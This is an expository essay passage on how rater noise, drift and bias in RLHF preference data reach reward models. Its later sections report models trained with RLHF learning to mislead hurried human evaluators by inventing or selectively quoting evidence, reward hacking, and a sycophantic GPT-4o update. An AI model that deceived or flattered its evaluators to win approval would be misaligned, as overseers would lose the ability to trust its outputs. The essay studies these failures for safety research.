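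A lapse of this kind doesn't smooth anything. Suppose that with probability $m$ a rater repeats her previous mark without reading the new response, and that responses arrive in random order. Expected approval is then

$$A(y) = (1-m)\,s(y) + m\,\bar{s},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average mark. All responses move toward the average in proportion, so their order stays the same. With $m = 0.3$ and an average of 5, an exploit worth 10 falls to 8.5 and an honest answer worth 6 falls to 5.7.

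A partial lapse can lower the exploit's score without lowering the honest answer's. Suppose the exploit depends on one phrase, and a rater who overlooks it gives the answer 4 instead of 10. The honest answer contains nothing so easy to miss, so it still scores 6. The exploit's average score falls below 6 only if raters overlook the phrase more than two-thirds of the time, so even this helpful kind of noise has to be heavy to change which answer wins.

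Tiredness can also introduce a bias. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 small photographs. It identifies only 18 whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. The effect of such declines on training would depend on the order of work. If responses arrive in random order, each has the same chance of reaching a tired rater, and tiredness acts as noise. If the long responses always come last, tired raters always judge them, and the errors no longer cancel.

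A rater's standards can also change from day to day. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled items from research papers, using "annoying" as one of the labels. On 80 hidden repeats, one rater kept 61 labels and the other kept 67. Their few changes into and out of "annoying" roughly balanced, so they look like zero-mean noise. But for one group of papers, the second rater's share of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, and was flat within each batch. That jump is a drift in severity, which cancels out when one rater compares two answers on the same day.

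Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes a subtler drift. An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. The cuts fell in much the same places, but the reader named the segments differently in every myth. The sequence of functions was similar but shifted by one step, which random slips wouldn't produce. The reader probably saw the same structure each time and applied the categories by a slightly different rule. With only one reader, the study shows only that such drift can happen.

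Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to stress and mood. They argue that the effects average out over many labels if raters' states vary around a stable norm, but persist if distressing work leaves raters in an altered state for long periods, even when each rater's state is independent of the others'. For example, raters under sustained strain might reward immediate comfort more than they otherwise would. They present this as a hypothesis and include a plan for testing it. The public evidence of strain comes mostly from people who screen harmful content.

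Some disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than lapses. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recruited four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Careful raters who disagree this much mostly have different tastes. Pooling their judgments dilutes a trick that suits one person's taste, but it doesn't protect against a trick that depends on exact wording and works on every reader.

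### Inconsistent judgments of harm

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that much of what raters record isn't a preference, and that raters' inconsistencies tend to go in one direction. Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses on a scale from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person rated an identical exchange twice and changed the score by at least 15 points. Because they selected cases with large changes, these cases don't show how often raters are consistent, but they suggest what goes wrong when raters are inconsistent.

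In 25 cases, the rater had little to form an opinion about. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. This is close to pure score noise, since nobody would read a greeting so differently each time. In another 14 cases, the rater seems to have weighed different considerations each time. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. That resembles perception noise. Four more cases suggest confusion or careless reading, as when someone gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the question. By this rough count, a little over half of the large changes would have no effect on narrow exploits.

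Their second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

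If wording caused these differences, people would be as sensitive to phrasing as many machine judges, and narrow exploits against them would be possible. But nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice. Ratings of the same words might have differed just as often, which would mean the wording had no effect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that attention checks and sensible ratings of obvious cases make general carelessness less likely, but neither measures how inconsistent people ordinarily are on borderline requests.

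The paper's most quoted result is that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Here "inconsistent" has a special meaning. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

$$\frac{\text{variance of the rater's marks within the theme}}{\text{variance expected from the same number of her marks drawn at random}}.$$

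A high ratio therefore means that a rater gave very different marks to different requests on the same theme, which may be because she is erratic or because she notices real differences between them. A rater who gives 90 to everything about self-harm and 40 to everything about hacking looks highly consistent, while one who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a dangerous one looks less consistent.

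The more consistent half of the raters gave marks 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes verdicts harsher. In a simulation with five raters per request and a threshold of 50, using only the consistent half flipped 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. The headline figure is close to their sum, so removing inconsistent raters may account for only the 17 flips. The verdicts were also unusually easy to flip, because Li and colleagues had drawn 64% of the requests from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

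The result is still evidence against treating all variation as zero-mean noise, because variable raters differed in severity from steady ones. But this is a difference between people, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting the variable raters would produce a better reward model.

### What reaches the model

Whatever form a rater's noise takes, the language model usually doesn't meet it directly. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons learns their average. Suppose raters prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with frequency $\bar{p}$, and the reward model predicts a frequency $p$. Its average training loss on this pair is

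$$-\bar{p}\log p - (1-\bar{p})\log(1-p).$$

The derivative is zero when $\bar{p}/p = (1-\bar{p})/(1-p)$, which means $p = \bar{p}$. The reward model then gives $y$ a lead of $\log\big(\bar{p}/(1-\bar{p})\big)$ every time, even though individual raters' judgments varied. In practice most pairs get only a few labels, so the reward model averages across similar answers, and any remaining noise becomes a fixed error in its scores.

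The effect of perception noise on the average does carry over to the reward model. Suppose a closing compliment wins 80% of comparisons among raters who read it, but only one in three reads that far and the rest choose at random. The compliment then wins 60% of comparisons overall, and the reward model gives it a lead of 0.41, instead of the 1.39 it would have if every rater read to the end. Raters' skimming permanently reduces the reward for the trick. This reduction applies only to tricks that raters had a chance to see. If the language model finds a string that exploits an accident in the reward model's own training, raters' inattention does not weaken it.

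Pooled choices also record which answer each rater prefers but not how strongly, so an answer that most raters slightly prefer can win even if the rest strongly dislike it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this kind of argument in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to question whether standard training satisfies users even on average. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, view RLHF more favourably when it limits the size of rewards.

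### Image alterations that sway people

Few researchers have searched directly for exploits against people, but some have tested people on image alterations built to fool machines. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten image classifiers at once, after adding a stage to the classifiers that imitates the early processing of the human eye. They showed people the photographs for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes than they did with unaltered photographs or with photographs that had the same alteration added upside down, so the alteration did more than make the picture hard to see. When the photograph showed neither option, the alteration shifted guesses toward the label it was built for.

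Such brief viewing might have caused the effect, but in a 2023 follow-up, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the version altered toward "cat" more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on the 255-step scale. The effect was slight at that size, and nobody mistook the photograph for a cat.

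These experiments support the idea that an exploit broad enough to fool many machines can carry over to people, though alterations that make classifiers confidently wrong only bias people's guesses. The two experiments used different questions, so they don't show how much looking longer reduces the effect.

### Wrong answers that pass a hurried check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training produces text that misleads people. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The story task used two reward models. One was trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and the other on judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests. Then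 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

Training raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The table shows how often people accepted the model's output on questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
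|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, argued consistently for false conclusions and wrote programs that were harder to read. These tricks worked on people who took no part in the training, so they were broad across raters.

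Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to faults in the set-up. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but had no way to check whether it was true. When they reran the training, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

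Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning also helped prevent reward hacking. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which they consider less severe.

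Their critique is strong evidence that the experiment exaggerates how readily ordinary training teaches a model to mislead, because a model that can earn reward by being right gains less from misleading people. It casts less doubt on the finding that fresh readers accepted more wrong answers, which doesn't depend on how the models learned to mislead them.

The time limit shows a weakness in the idea that noise filters out exploits. The stories were about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and take around fifteen minutes to read. In three minutes, a reader can check only a few claims. Perception noise lowers narrow peaks in the average score, but it also fills in narrow dips, such as the one a false sentence causes in a good-looking answer. Suppose an answer gets 8 from readers who miss its invented quotation and 2 from those who catch it. If one reader in five catches it, the answer averages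 6.8 and beats an honest answer that scores 6. The honest answer wins only if more than a third of readers notice the invention. Inattention therefore protects tricks that depend on going unnoticed, even though it weakens tricks that raters have to notice to reward.

### Lists, bold text and flattery

Formatting affects raters' judgments even when they pay almost no attention. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared winning and losing answers in about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and about 170,000 verdicts by GPT-4.

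| Feature | Human votes: winners | Human votes: losers | GPT-4: winners | GPT-4: losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains an emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

If the two answers in each human vote used lists and bold text independently of each other, an answer with a list would beat one without about 58% of the time, and the figure for bold text would be about 63%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour longer answers, bold text and lists, but only GPT-4 favours emojis.

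Part of the human preference for formatting may be deserved, because a list makes a recipe easier to follow and stronger chatbots may use more lists. To separate format from content, a researcher has to compare an answer with and without its formatting. Zhang and colleagues did this with 200 pairs for each feature, but only for machine judges. GPT-4 preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with a list 75.8% of the time. Not all human raters favor lists. In the assistant comparisons used in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, raters chose lists no more often than they rejected them.

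A rare taste can become a broad exploit. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with lists from a set of 71,600 comparisons, and the resulting reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. When they added about 500 comparisons (0.7% of the set) in which the answer with a list always won, the figure rose to 77.5%. No other comparison involved a list, so nothing offset the added ones. A single rater's taste could dominate a reward model in the same way if she alone judged answers with a certain feature. Averaging over raters removes personal quirks only where several raters have judged the same feature.

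Chatbot Arena's operators adjusted for style in 2024 by adding length and counts of headings, bold passages and list items to the statistical model behind their rankings. Length had by far the strongest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment can overcorrect, because some answers are longer for a good reason. Random votes are a smaller problem for such rankings in principle, since they pull every win rate toward one half, but they matter when votes are few. Zhao and colleagues simulated careless visitors by replacing 10% of 55,000 votes with random ones, and two of the three models they tracked moved five places.

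The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns flattery. The new reward signals in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update included clicks that favoured agreeable answers. According to the company's account, these signals weakened the main one, which had been holding flattery in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to favourable test results and to the users who seemed to like the update. So the flattery pleased a varied pool of people who clicked on single answers, while a few people who examined the model closely sensed a problem. Some users may have valued the warmth for good reason, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether the praise helped or misled them.

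### General and personal persuasion

A varied pool of raters would dilute tricks that depend on the individual, but experiments on political persuasion suggest that general tactics are more effective than personalized ones. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about more than 700 political issues, and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model for persuasion increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a better tactic increased the effect by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added much less. The most effective general tactic was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence.

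Some of the models' success at persuasion may reflect real merit, since evidence is a legitimate reason to change one's mind. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A rater who checks few claims would reward both the useful facts and the false claims, and so would almost any other rater.

Personal tactics can still work in some settings. The same year, Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported on debates among 900 people in which GPT-4 was given basic facts about some opponents, such as age and political affiliation. With those facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the debates in which one side was more persuasive, and without them there was no clear difference. Although a model trained on a pooled reward can't learn to please one particular anonymous rater this way, it can learn to adapt to whatever users reveal about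 themselves in their prompts, which is a tactic that works on many people.
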